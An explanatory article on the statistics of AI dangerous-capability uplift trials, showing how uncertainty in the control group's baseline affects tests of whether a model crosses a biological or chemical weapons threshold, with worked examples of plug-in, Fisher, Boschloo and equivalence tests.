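# Testing whether an AI model exceeds a dangerous-capability threshold when the control-group baseline is uncertain

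## What is tested, and why the control group matters

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by talking a novice through producing a virus. AI developers run them, usually before a release, and check the results against their written safety policies. These policies set dangerous-capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer says the risk changes and stronger safeguards become necessary. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

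A threshold can be absolute (the model can do a certain task) or relative (people succeed at the task much more often with the model than without it). Several of the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are relative. Google's concerns the "uplift" a model gives to actors with low to medium resources, compared with "a baseline without generative AI" (specified in a footnote). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025, reproduced in the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*) compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes one of its thresholds relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call the underlying quantity harmful capability uplift, meaning the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm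 beyond what conventional tools already allow.

An uplift trial is the direct way to measure this. The evaluator randomly splits participants into two groups, or arms, that attempt the same task. The treated arm has the model and the control arm does not. In the trials that Anthropic describes in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Both arms had the internet, and the treated arm also had a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, without its safeguards. Biodefense experts then graded the plans. Other trials take place in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes one in which researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with both the internet and large language models (LLMs). The novices attempted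 five laboratory tasks that together model the building of a virus from its genetic material.

The treated group's score means little without the control group's. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with LLMs scored 0.534 on average on a set of long-form virology tasks, while novices without them scored 0.582, so the models made no clear difference. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with LLMs scored only 0.277, but that was more than five times the 0.051 scored by novices without them. The treated groups' scores alone would have made the long-form result look more worrying. Similarly, in a 2024 Anthropic pilot of eight people in a wet lab, everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only participants, and the company saw no evidence of uplift.

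The control group can also use AI. In a model-against-reference-model trial, it uses an older model, and the evaluator measures how much the new one adds. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, using either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, two of Anthropic's models. Those with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. Some trials compare the new model with both an older model and no AI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes one in which biologists wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Of the biologists, 12 worked with Mythos Preview, 10 with Opus 4.6 and 6 with the internet only.

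Six people is a small group to base a comparison on. Their average performance is only an estimate of how well such people do without the model, and another six people would have given a different estimate. The statistics that follow account for this uncertainty.

### A small trial and the terms for analysing it

In a hypothetical trial with 10 people in each arm, each person either completes the task or fails. One person succeeds in the control arm (x_C = 1 out of n_C = 10) and four succeed in the treated arm (x_T = 4 out of n_T = 10). The true success rates, p_C and p_T, are the rates the evaluator would find by running the trial with an unlimited number of similar people, so they can't be observed directly. The baseline is p_C. The uplift ratio, R, is p_T divided by p_C, and the trial's estimate of it is 4.

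If the treated arm does better, the model may have helped, or the arm may have happened to get better people. A statistical test checks whether the data are strong enough to reject a null hypothesis, which here is that the model adds nothing to the baseline, so p_T = p_C and R = 1. Physicists call the equivalent hypothesis "background-only".

Suppose for a moment that the baseline is known to be exactly 10%. If the model adds nothing, each treated participant also succeeds with probability 10%, and the number of successes among ten follows the binomial distribution. The chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes are 0.349, 0.387, 0.194 and 0.057. Whatever remains is the chance of 4 or more:

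1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194 + 0.057) = 0.013

This is a p-value, the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is one-sided because only an excess of successes counts as extreme. It is commonly misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, an error physicists still warn one another about.

To turn a p-value into a decision, the evaluator fixes a nominal level in advance, often 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below that level. In the example, 3 successes would have given a p-value of 0.070, so rejection requires at least 4. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, which here means announcing uplift from a model that provides none. The size of a test is its largest probability of making a Type I error. With a known baseline of 10%, the size here is 1.3%, well under the nominal 5%,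 because the number of successes is a whole number and no cutoff gives exactly 5%.

Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. If the model raises the success rate to 40%, the treated arm reaches 4 successes about 62% of the time, so the power against that alternative is about 62%. In the other 38% of trials, the evaluator would miss a fourfold uplift.

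Many reports give a confidence interval for the uplift, either alongside a test or in place of one. The interval's coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval that contains the true value only 85% of the time "undercovers", and physicists use the same word for a test whose Type I error rate exceeds its nominal level.

All of this arithmetic assumed a baseline of exactly 10%, but the evaluator does not know its exact value. The baseline is a nuisance parameter, an unknown quantity that affects the answer but is not what the evaluator is testing.

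### Counting photons on and off the source

Gamma-ray astronomers have the same difficulty whenever they look for a faint source. They point the telescope at a spot in the sky and count photons, but some or all of those photons are background that would arrive even without a source. So they also count photons from an empty patch nearby. Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker, in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, call this the on/off problem. The first count, n_on, includes background and any signal, while the second, n_off, includes only background. Particle physicists similarly use a "sideband", a range of measured values next to the one where a new particle would show up.

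The two observations can differ in length. The exposure ratio, tau, is the amount of off-source observation divided by the amount of on-source observation. In the simplest case, it is the ratio of the two observing times. An astronomer who spends three hours off the source and one hour on it has a tau of 3, and estimates the background in the on-source count as n_off / tau.

An uplift trial has the same parts:

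| Telescope | Uplift trial | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Photons on the source, n_on | Successes in the treated arm, x_T | 4 |
| Photons off the source, n_off | Successes in the control arm, x_C | 1 |
| Exposure ratio, tau | n_C / n_T | 10 / 10 = 1 |
| Estimated background, n_off / tau | Successes to expect in the treated arm without uplift, x_C / tau | 1 |
| No source | No uplift, p_T = p_C | To be tested |

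The correspondence between photon counts and trial successes is close but not exact. Photon counts follow the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate. They have no upper limit, whereas ten participants can produce at most ten successes. Modeling the treated arm's count as Poisson with a mean of 1 gives a p-value of 0.019 for 4 or more successes, compared with 0.013 from the binomial, so the choice of distribution matters a little even at this scale. Also, a source can only add photons, while a model can make people worse at a task by giving them bad advice.

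### What happens when the estimate stands in for the truth

The easiest approach, called a plug-in test, treats the control arm's observed rate as the true baseline. In the example, one success in ten becomes a baseline of exactly 10%, which gives a p-value of 0.013, so the evaluator reports uplift at the 5% level. Physicists have done the same by putting the estimated background into the Poisson formula. Cousins and colleagues find that any method that ignores the background's uncertainty overstates the significance of a result, especially when tau is below 1 or the total count is small, as in the example, where it is five.

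With only ten people in the control group, its result is compatible with many baselines. If the true baseline were 20%, ten people would still produce one success or none 38% of the time, and at 30% they would do so 15% of the time. The p-value for 4 treated successes is 0.013 if the baseline is 10%, but 0.12 if it is 20% and 0.35 if it is 30%.

A stricter check is to calculate how often the plug-in test rejects when the model has no effect. With so few participants, this needs no simulation. Suppose both true rates are 10% and each arm has 10 people. We can then go through the control arm's possible results one at a time. Each result gives a plug-in baseline, which determines how many treated successes are needed to reject at the 5% level. The binomial distribution gives the chance of reaching that number.

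| Control successes | Chance of this result | Treated successes needed to reject | Chance of reaching them | Contribution to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 1 | 65.1% | 22.7% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 4 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 5 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3 or more | 7.0% | 6 or more | under 0.02% | under 0.01% |

The last column adds up to 23%. A test that advertises a 5% error rate has one more than four times as high.

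Nearly all of it comes from the first row. When nobody in the control arm succeeds, the plug-in baseline is zero, which implies that a treated success is impossible. A single treated success then gives a p-value of exactly zero, and the test rejects with apparent certainty. But at a true success rate of 10%, a control arm of ten people has no successes about one time in three. We would expect this result especially when novices attempt hard tasks.

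Declining to test whenever the control arm has no successes fixes the procedure at a baseline of 10%, but not at higher baselines. At 10%, the error rate drops to about 0.5%, which is lower than it needs to be. When both true rates are 30%, the control arm has no successes only 3% of the time, yet the plug-in test still rejects in 12% of trials. About 9 of those 12 percentage points come from control arms that had at least one success but, by chance, fewer than expected. The plug-in test's size, meaning its worst-case error rate over all possible baselines, is about 25%, which occurs at a baseline near 7%.

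Luck in the control arm can also hide a real effect. Suppose the true success rate is 10% without the model and 40% with it. About one time in five, the control arm will get 2 successes instead of 1. The plug-in test then requires 5 successes in the treated arm, and the chance of detecting the uplift falls from 62% to 37%.

Nor do larger groups cure the problem if both arms grow together. In a large trial with no uplift, the difference between the two observed rates varies for two reasons, chance in the treated arm and chance in the control arm. Writing p for the common true rate, the variance of the difference is

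p(1 − p)/n_T + p(1 − p)/n_C = (1 + 1/tau) × p(1 − p)/n_T

The plug-in test accounts for only the first term on the left. With equal arms, tau is 1 and the real variance is twice what the test assumes. A 5% one-sided test rejects when the difference exceeds 1.645 assumed standard deviations, which is only 1.645/√2 = 1.16 real standard deviations. Chance alone produces a larger difference about 12% of the time, whether each arm has 200 people or 2,000. Other tests, including exact tests for two groups and the Cousins-Highland method, also account for the baseline's uncertainty.

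The plug-in test takes the control result as exact, so its false-alarm rate depends on the size of the control arm relative to the treated arm. The Mythos Preview trial had 6 people in its internet-only arm and 12 with the new model, so this ratio, tau, was one half. In a large trial with those proportions, the plug-in test would raise false alarms about 17% of the time. With four control participants for every treated one, the rate would be 7%.

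## Stating the threshold as a hypothesis

The tests so far check whether a model adds anything to the baseline. Safety policies usually set a higher threshold. In version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic places one threshold at AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. Before testing this, an evaluator has to decide who counts as having a basic background, which task stands in for making the weapon, what the control arm may use, and how much help is significant. The threshold then becomes a claim about two success rates. For example, the claim could be that people with one college biology course complete a certain laboratory task at least five times as often with the model as with a search engine. In symbols, p_T ≥ 5 × p_C, or R ≥ 5.

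*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) advises evaluators to settle the threshold at the design stage, because a dispute then does far less damage than one after the results are in. A developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the data can also choose one that the model falls below.

### Who gets the help, and compared with what

The main frameworks differ on nearly all of these choices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, uses the same 2021 baseline as its Preparedness Framework. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Amazon turned this kind of language into a rule. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans,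 some with a model and some with only a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written with a model.

| Source | Who gets the help | Compared with | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | "significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Enough to replace world-leading specialists |
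| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "meaningful" assistance |
| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Enough for additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Gupta and colleagues | People with little or no training in the field | Public tools | A significant gain of at least 10% of the scoring range |

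Small differences in which users count can change the baseline. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a basic technical background, whereas Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with a completed biology degree from the biological part of their study. Without the model, biology graduates would probably do better than people without that degree, so the same model could show a smaller ratio among users who fit Anthropic's definition than among those who fit Amazon's.

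The dates also matter, because GPT-4 was available in 2023 but not in 2021. Anthropic names no baseline for known weapons. Similarly, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), many thresholds leave unclear whether the people in the comparison have AI. An evaluator working today can only approximate a 2021 baseline, because they can block chatbots but can't restore the internet of that year.

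The large advantage of a fixed date is that it counts gains that build up over several releases. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, accept that comparing a new model with other available models can show the marginal risk of releasing it, but they call relying only on that comparison a "slippery slope". Suppose each new model makes users 1.5 times as successful as the last one did. No release would exceed a threshold of 2 when compared with its predecessor, yet after four releases users would be about five times as successful as at the start. Google avoids this problem when it decides whether a model has reached the threshold, because it uses a fixed baseline. But it also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

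None of the three developers' frameworks sets a numerical threshold for weapons uplift. Anthropic has used ratios of 2.8 and 5 to judge its own trials, but its policy sets neither as the threshold. The policy's criteria for AI research do include a number, a doubling of the rate of progress. California's act and the European code leave developers to write their own thresholds. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm partly as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but a trial measures how much the model helps, not how much harm results.

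### Three null hypotheses

The evaluator therefore has to supply the threshold ratio, R*. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that would worry a safety team, and we use R* = 5 here.

There are now three different null hypotheses to choose from. To keep the choice separate from the uncertainty in the control arm, suppose again that the evaluator knows the baseline is exactly 10%. A fivefold uplift then means a true success rate of 50%. With ten treated participants and a 5% level, the tests work out as follows:

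| Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows | Successes needed to reject | p-value for 4 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift (R = 1) | The model helps | 4 or more | 0.013 |
| Uplift at or below the threshold (R ≤ 5) | Danger ruled in | 9 or 10 | 0.83 |
| Uplift at or above the threshold (R ≥ 5) | Danger ruled out | 0 or 1 | 0.38 |

Each null hypothesis about the threshold covers a range of ratios. The evaluator calculates the p-value at R = 5 because a mistaken rejection is more likely there than anywhere else in the range.

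Four successes out of ten show that the model helps, but no result from two to eight successes would show whether the uplift is above or below fivefold. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger sample when the confidence interval for the uplift includes the threshold, as it does here.

Raman and colleagues list two options for judging whether a model's uplift is below the threshold R*. The first skips the threshold tests and checks only whether the estimated uplift is above or below R*. The second is much stricter and requires the upper end of the confidence interval to be below R*. If a model's true uplift is exactly R*, the estimate will fall below R* by chance about half the time, but the upper end of a 95% interval will do so only about 2.5% of the time.

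The Amazon rule has a similar weakness. It requires a statistically significant difference from zero and an observed gain of at least 10% of the range, both when participants use the model to write a plan from scratch and when they use it to revise an existing one. A model whose true gain is exactly 10% would fall short about half the time in each comparison. Gupta and colleagues reported no material uplift where the results missed these criteria, as in biology, although neither criterion tests whether the data exclude a gain of 10%. Their groups of 35 to 49 people may be large enough to exclude it, but showing that takes a separate test.

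### Why "no significant uplift" does not show safety

A trial can fail to reject R = 1 because the model has no effect or because the trial is too small. One of the trials that Vaccaro and colleagues review had ten people per arm and found no significant effect. If a trial of that size used a pass-or-fail task and the model raised the true success rate from 10% to 50%, a standard exact test at the 5% level would miss this fivefold uplift 53% of the time.

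Vaccaro and colleagues recommend following up a non-significant result with an equivalence test, which asks whether the effect is small enough to ignore. The usual version is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. The evaluator chooses lower and upper bounds in advance, such as R = 1/5 and R = 5, then tests two null hypotheses, that the ratio is at or below the lower bound and that it is at or above the upper bound. Rejecting both, each at the 5% level, lets the evaluator conclude that the true ratio lies between the bounds. The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. If the true ratio is outside the bounds, one of the null hypotheses is true, and the evaluator would have to reject it to reach the wrong conclusion, which happens at most 5% of the time.

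In a hypothetical trial with 200 people per arm, 20 succeed without the model and 30 with it, so the estimated ratio is 1.5. By the usual large-sample approximation, the p-value against no uplift is 0.07, which would be reported as "no significant difference". The p-value against R ≥ 5 is below 0.0001, so the trial rules out a fivefold uplift. The p-value against R ≥ 2 is 0.14, so the trial does not rule out a doubling. A reader who sees only "no significant difference" can't tell which of these uplifts the trial rules out.

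For a dangerous capability, only the upper bound matters, since a model that makes would-be attackers worse at their task doesn't pose this danger. The evaluator can therefore drop the lower test and keep the test of R ≥ R*. Medical researchers use the same logic in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an old one by more than a set margin.

Failing to reject R = 1 is evidence against a dangerous uplift only if the trial had high power to detect one. A trial with 95% power against a fivefold uplift would miss such an uplift only 5% of the time, so a non-significant result is real evidence against it. But the power calculation relies on a guess about the baseline. If the true baseline is half the guess, both arms will have fewer successes and the real power will be lower. A direct test of R ≥ 5 instead uses the counts the trial produced.

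### Ratio or difference

A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold, but if 100 people attempted the task, the model would add 4 successes in the first case and 60 in the second. Expected harm depends on the number of added successes, and Google's phrase "additional expected harm" seems to refer to a difference rather than a ratio. The Amazon rule also uses a difference. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a rise from 1% to 5% would fall short of its 10% minimum, while a rise from 60% to 70% would meet it, even though the ratio is only 1.17.

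Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because people understand it easily and it has no units, so an evaluator can compare tasks with different scoring systems. An evaluator who knows little about the other obstacles in a real attack can also carry the ratio over from a trial more safely than the difference, as long as the model has no effect on those obstacles. Suppose one in ten attackers who complete the trial task would get past them. The rates of 15% and 75% then shrink to 1.5% and 7.5%. The ratio is still 5, but the difference drops from 60 percentage points to 6.

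The ratio has a ceiling, though, because nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time. At any baseline above 20%, a fivefold uplift is impossible, so a developer who tests on a task that easy with R* = 5 will always find the model below the threshold, however much it helps. Ratios of average scores also depend on where the scale starts. If graders give everyone 10 extra points for trivial steps, scores of 5 and 25 become 15 and 35, and the ratio falls from 5 to 2.3 while the difference stays at 20.

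Even a threshold defined as a doubling needs a stated scale. Anthropic explains that if a normal year of AI progress is a ninefold gain in effective computing power, doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in a year, because two successive ninefold gains multiply to 81.

A developer could require both a minimum ratio and a minimum difference, so that neither a rise from 1% to 5% nor a rise from 60% to 70% would cross the threshold. The evaluator has to state the chosen measure or combination in the null hypothesis, because a trial can rule out a fivefold uplift without ruling out a gain of 10 points.

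### When the baseline is zero

If nobody can do the task without the model, the ratio's denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating the resulting infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has turned someone who couldn't do the task into a threat. They say this flag calls for the highest level of scrutiny.

The proposal makes sense if the true baseline success rate is zero. But an evaluator observes only a control arm with no successes, which in a small trial is weak evidence that the true rate is zero. Zero successes among ten people are compatible, at the 5% level, with any true baseline up to about 26%. Showing with 95% confidence that the baseline is even below 1% requires 299 control participants, none of whom succeed. The flag is also the same whether the treated arm has one success or nine, and it shares the plug-in test's main source of false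 alarms. With ten people per arm and a true success rate of 10% in both, a model that has no effect would trigger the flag in 23% of trials.

An evaluator can test the hypothesis p_T ≤ 5 × p_C whatever the control arm's result, even if it has no successes, because the inequality involves no division. The difference between p_T and p_C also stays defined. An infinite estimate of the ratio is a good reason to look harder at a model, but the evaluator still needs a test to find out how strong the evidence is.

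### Which error to guard against

Gekker and colleagues point out that missing a danger can lead to a risky release, while false alarms from an overly strict evaluation restrict useful models and can discredit the evaluation by the time a real risk appears.

Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They want trials to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern at a 5% significance level, and they want lenient corrections for multiple testing. The Bonferroni correction, which the Amazon team used, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each one must use a 0.25% level. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this can hide real risks and ask for corrected and uncorrected p-values to be reported side by side.

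By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new claims that AI caused an effect, because the field is young, researchers have many ways to analyze their data, and early false positives could set bad precedents. The guidelines allow a looser level for direct replications and very large preregistered trials, and they suggest equivalence testing for claims of little or no effect.

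These recommendations conflict if the null hypothesis is "no uplift", because the level then limits false alarms and only the trial's power limits missed dangers. With R ≥ R* as the null hypothesis, the roles are reversed. The ten-person example with a known baseline of 10% shows the size of the effect:

| Null hypothesis | Level | The model passes with | A harmless model (R = 1) fails | A model with fivefold uplift passes |
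|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 5% | 3 successes or fewer | 1.3% | 17% |
| R = 1 | 0.5% | 4 or fewer | 0.2% | 38% |
| R ≥ 5 | 5% | 1 or none | 26% | 1.1% |
| R ≥ 5 | 0.5% | none | 65% | 0.1% |

If the null hypothesis is "no uplift", moving to the stricter significance level more than doubles the chance of passing a dangerous model. If the null hypothesis is R ≥ 5, the same change makes that mistake about ten times rarer but also makes harmless models less likely to pass.

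Changing the null hypothesis also removes much of the argument about multiple testing. If a model has to pass on every task, the evaluator needs no Bonferroni correction, because a model that is dangerous on one task can pass overall only if it wrongly passes the test on that task. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) needs no correction for the same reason.

A significance level of 0.005 suits a researcher who wants to claim that a model gives uplift. A developer who wants to release a model usually claims the opposite. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, write that Google DeepMind would typically use dangerous-capability evaluations to argue that a model lacks the ability to cause harm and needs no mitigations. To support that argument, the developer must reject the hypothesis that R ≥ R*.

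OpenAI describes a practice that fits this null hypothesis. Out of caution, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. The company does not attach an error rate to "rule out", and it makes the final decision by weighing all the evidence. As a statistical rule, the practice would produce many false alarms with small groups. In the ten-person example, a completely harmless model would be treated as crossing the threshold about a quarter of the time at the 5% level, even if the evaluator knew the baseline exactly.

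## Exact tests for two small groups

The plug-in p-value of 0.013 assumed a baseline of exactly 10%, but the true baseline is unknown. An exact test removes the baseline from the calculation. In the running example, it takes the total of five successes as fixed and calculates the probability that at least four of them would come from the treated arm if the treatment had no effect.

"Exact" here means that the false-alarm rate never exceeds the nominal level, however small the groups. Fay and Hunsberger (2019) count at least four uses of the word in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* and adopt this one. The false-alarm rate need not equal the nominal level, and with ten people per arm it can be far lower.

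### Splitting the total

The algebra is shortest for photon counts. Let μ_T and μ_C be the true average counts in the treated and control arms, and let x = x_T + x_C be the total observed. If the two counts are independent and Poisson, the probability of seeing both is

[e^(−μ_T) × μ_T^(x_T) / x_T!] × [e^(−μ_C) × μ_C^(x_C) / x_C!]

Now write μ for the combined average, μ_T + μ_C, and ρ for the treated arm's share of it, μ_T/μ. Replacing μ_T with ρμ and μ_C with (1 − ρ)μ, then multiplying and dividing by x!, gives

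[e^(−μ) × μ^x / x!] × [x!/(x_T! × x_C!) × ρ^(x_T) × (1 − ρ)^(x_C)]

The first bracket is the Poisson probability of the total. The second is the binomial probability of the split, as if each success were a coin flip that lands in the treated arm with probability ρ. If the model adds nothing, the control arm expects tau times as many successes as the treated arm, whatever the baseline, so

ρ = 1/(1 + tau)

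The baseline affects only the total. Statisticians call it "conditioning on the total" when they take x as given and test only the split.

With ten people in each arm, tau is 1 and ρ is one half. The p-value is the chance of at least four heads in five fair coin flips, which is (5 + 1)/32 = 0.188. This is well above 0.05, although the plug-in test showed uplift at the 5% level on the same data.

*Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) traces the method to a 1940 paper by Przyborowski and Wilenski. It was a long time before anyone applied the method to the on/off problem, and Cousins and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers that had done so. The method assumes that tau is known. According to the *PHYSTAT Informal Review* (2024), further problems arise in particle physics when tau comes from other measurements with sizable uncertainty. An uplift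 trial avoids this because the evaluator knows how many people were in each arm.

The same cancellation works for a threshold ratio. If the true uplift is R*, the treated arm expects R* × p_C × n_T successes and the control arm expects p_C × n_C, or tau × p_C × n_T. Both contain p_C × n_T, so it drops out of the share:

ρ = R*/(R* + tau)

*Testing time variability of gamma-ray flux* (2013) gives this general form for photon counts, with one p-value for an excess over the chosen ratio and another for a deficit. For a fivefold threshold and equal-sized arms, ρ is 5/6. The chance of four or more treated successes out of five is then 0.80, and the chance of four or fewer is 0.60, so the trial doesn't show whether the model's effect is above or below the threshold.

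### When each person can succeed only once

The coin-flip calculation suits counts with no fixed limit, such as photons detected or software bugs found in model runs. In a pass-or-fail trial, each participant can succeed only once. If the first four successes all come from the treated arm, only six of its ten people could be the fifth, compared with all ten in the control arm. Lopsided splits are therefore less likely than the coin-flip calculation suggests.

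Fisher's exact test accounts for this. If the model adds nothing, all 20 participants have the same success rate, p. Each set of five people then has probability p^5 × (1 − p)^15 of being the ones who succeed. Given that five people succeeded, every set of five is equally likely, whatever p is. There are 15,504 ways to choose five people from 20. In 2,100 of them, four come from the treated arm and one from the control arm, and in 252 all five come from the treated arm. The p-value is therefore (2,100 + 252)/15,504 = 0.152.

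| Treated successes out of five | Coin flips (Poisson counts) | Fisher (one success per person) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 15.6% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 31.3% | 34.8% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 34.8% |
| 4 | 15.6% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The two methods nearly agree when successes are rare in large groups. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, four of the 77 people with LLMs and five of the 76 with only the internet completed the core sequence of tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a one-sided Fisher p-value of 0.759, and the coin-flip version gives 0.752. The researchers had planned a large-sample z-test, but because so few people succeeded, they switched to Fisher's test before they learned who was in which arm.

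Fisher's test is harder to adapt to a threshold ratio. Fay and Hunsberger explain that, once the total number of successes is fixed, the success rates affect the probability of each split between the arms only through the odds ratio. The odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the odds ratio is the treated arm's odds divided by the control arm's. The odds ratio for a given uplift depends on the baseline. A fivefold uplift from 1% to 5% has an odds ratio of 5.2, but one from 15% to 75% has an odds ratio of 17.

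An odds-ratio test can still rule danger out, because the odds ratio is at least as large as the uplift ratio whenever the model helps. Data that reject every odds ratio of 5 or more therefore also reject every uplift of fivefold or more. For the laboratory trial, this test gives a p-value of 0.010 against a fivefold uplift and 0.15 against a twofold uplift. Nine successes among 153 people were therefore enough to rule out a fivefold uplift in completing the sequence with the models of mid-2025, but not a twofold uplift.

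In the running example, the same test gives a p-value of 0.73 against a fivefold uplift. With ten people per arm, the test can rule out a fivefold uplift only if at least two people in the control arm succeed. If exactly two do, nobody in the treated arm can succeed. At a true baseline of 10%, a harmless model would pass about 13% of the time, compared with 74% if the evaluator knew the baseline.

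This shortcut doesn't work for ruling danger in, because an uplift of fivefold or less can have any odds ratio. At a baseline of 20%, a fivefold uplift means that everyone with the model succeeds, and the odds ratio is infinite. With ten people per arm and these true rates, all the treated participants succeed and all the control participants fail with probability 0.8^10, or 11%. A test that rejected R ≤ 5 on this result would therefore have a false-alarm rate of at least 11%. So no exact test at the 5% level can show that an uplift exceeds fivefold with ten people per arm, whatever the data. The control arm would need at least 14 people.

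### What whole numbers cost

Suppose again that the model has no effect and both true rates are 10%. With ten people per arm, Fisher's test at a nominal 5% level rejects in only about 0.5% of trials.

When there are few successes, they can be split between the two arms in only a few ways. With three successes in total, the most extreme split is three in the treated arm and none in the control arm. Its p-value is 0.105, so the test can't reject at the 5% level. At a true success rate of 10%, 87% of trials have three successes or fewer. With four successes, the test rejects only on a 4–0 split, which has a p-value of 0.043. The next split, 3–1, has a p-value of 0.29, so the false positive rate stays below 5%.

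The false-alarm rate is higher at other baselines, but it peaks at only 2.1%, when both true rates are 50%. Fisher's test with ten people per arm and a 5% cutoff therefore has a size of 2.1%, so it misses real uplift more often than a test with a size of 5% would.

Model comparisons with very few runs have the same problem. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a benchmark of language models in Indian languages and contexts, describes a pilot with five questions per task for each model. It compares the best and worst model on each task with a two-sided Fisher's test at the 5% level. With five answers each, the only significant results are 5 correct against 0, 5 against 1, and 4 against 0, so even 4 against 1 is not significant. Five questions can support little more than preliminary and exploratory comparisons, which is how the paper describes them.

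Discreteness can even make a larger trial less powerful. In an example from Fay and Hunsberger, a trial with four people per arm uses Fisher's test at a one-sided 2.5% level. The test rejects only if everyone in the treated arm succeeds and everyone in the control arm fails. Adding a fifth person to the treated arm doesn't relax this requirement, so five people have to succeed instead of four. If the true success rates are 10% in the control arm and 80% in the treated arm, the extra participant lowers the power from 27% to 21%.

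One remedy is to count only half the probability of the observed result, which gives the "mid-p" value. In the running example, this lowers the p-value from 0.152 to 0.084. The mid-p test does not guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, but it often comes close to doing so. Fay and Hunsberger cite calculations for 3,125 combinations of group size and success rate, in which the test typically kept its error rate at or below 5% in 90 to 95% of cases.

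### Taking the worst case over all baselines

An unconditional test keeps the guarantee without fixing the total. With ten people per arm, there are 11 × 11 = 121 possible results. The evaluator ranks them by how strongly they suggest uplift, then adds up the probabilities of the observed result and every result that ranks at least as high. That sum depends on the baseline, so the evaluator calculates it for every baseline from 0 to 100% and uses the largest value as the p-value, which keeps the guarantee whatever the true baseline is.

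The statistician George Barnard proposed this approach in the 1940s. His own ranking starts with the most extreme result, then repeatedly adds the remaining result with the lowest worst-case p-value. This method is powerful but slow to compute. Many people now call any test of this kind "Barnard's test".

The p-value depends heavily on how the test ranks possible results. In the running example, ranking them by the simple difference between the two success rates gives a p-value of 0.132, with the worst case at a baseline of 50%. Boschloo's test instead ranks results by their Fisher p-values. The results that rank at least as high as four successes against one then include three against none and six against two, but not five against two. Their combined probability is 0.069 at a baseline of 20% and 0.062 at 50%. It peaks at 0.076 near 26%, and this maximum is Boschloo's p-value, half of Fisher's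 0.152.

Boschloo's p-value is never larger than Fisher's. Both tests keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%, but Fisher's test does so separately for each possible total number of successes, and its rate usually falls well below 5%. Boschloo's test has to meet the limit only across all totals together, so it can reject in more cases. With ten people per arm and one success in the control group, Boschloo's test rejects "no uplift" at five successes in the model group, while Fisher's test requires six. With two control successes, Boschloo's test requires six and Fisher's requires seven. If the model raises the success rate from 10% to 50%, Fisher's test misses the uplift 53% of the time and Boschloo's misses it 39% of the time.

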